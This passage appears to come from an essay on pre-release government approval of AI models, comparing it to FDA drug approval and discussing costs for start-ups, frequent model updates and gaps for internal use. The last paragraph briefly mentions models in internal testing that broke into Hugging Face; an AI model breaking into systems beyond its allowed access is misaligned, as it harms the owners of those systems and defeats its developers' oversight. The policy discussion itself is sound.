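But requiring approval favors companies with enough cash to wait for it. If approval took six months, the lorry start-up would run out of money before it could launch. The FDA can waive its application fee for a small company's first drug, but the company still has to pay salaries during a delay. Lawmakers could limit the damage by requiring approval only for the most capable models, whose developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

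The regulator would also need to know what to test. A drug doesn't change after approval, but AI developers update their models every few months, and Waymo's software changes constantly. A company might put off fixing a known fault if every update needed full approval, but if updates needed none, it could get a cautious version approved and then add the risky features.

Approval before release would also miss models still in internal testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face. A developer might even use its strongest model more internally while it waits for permission to sell it. To address that risk, regulators would have to approve some internal uses, or at least inspect a developer's safeguards before it gave a new model internet access.
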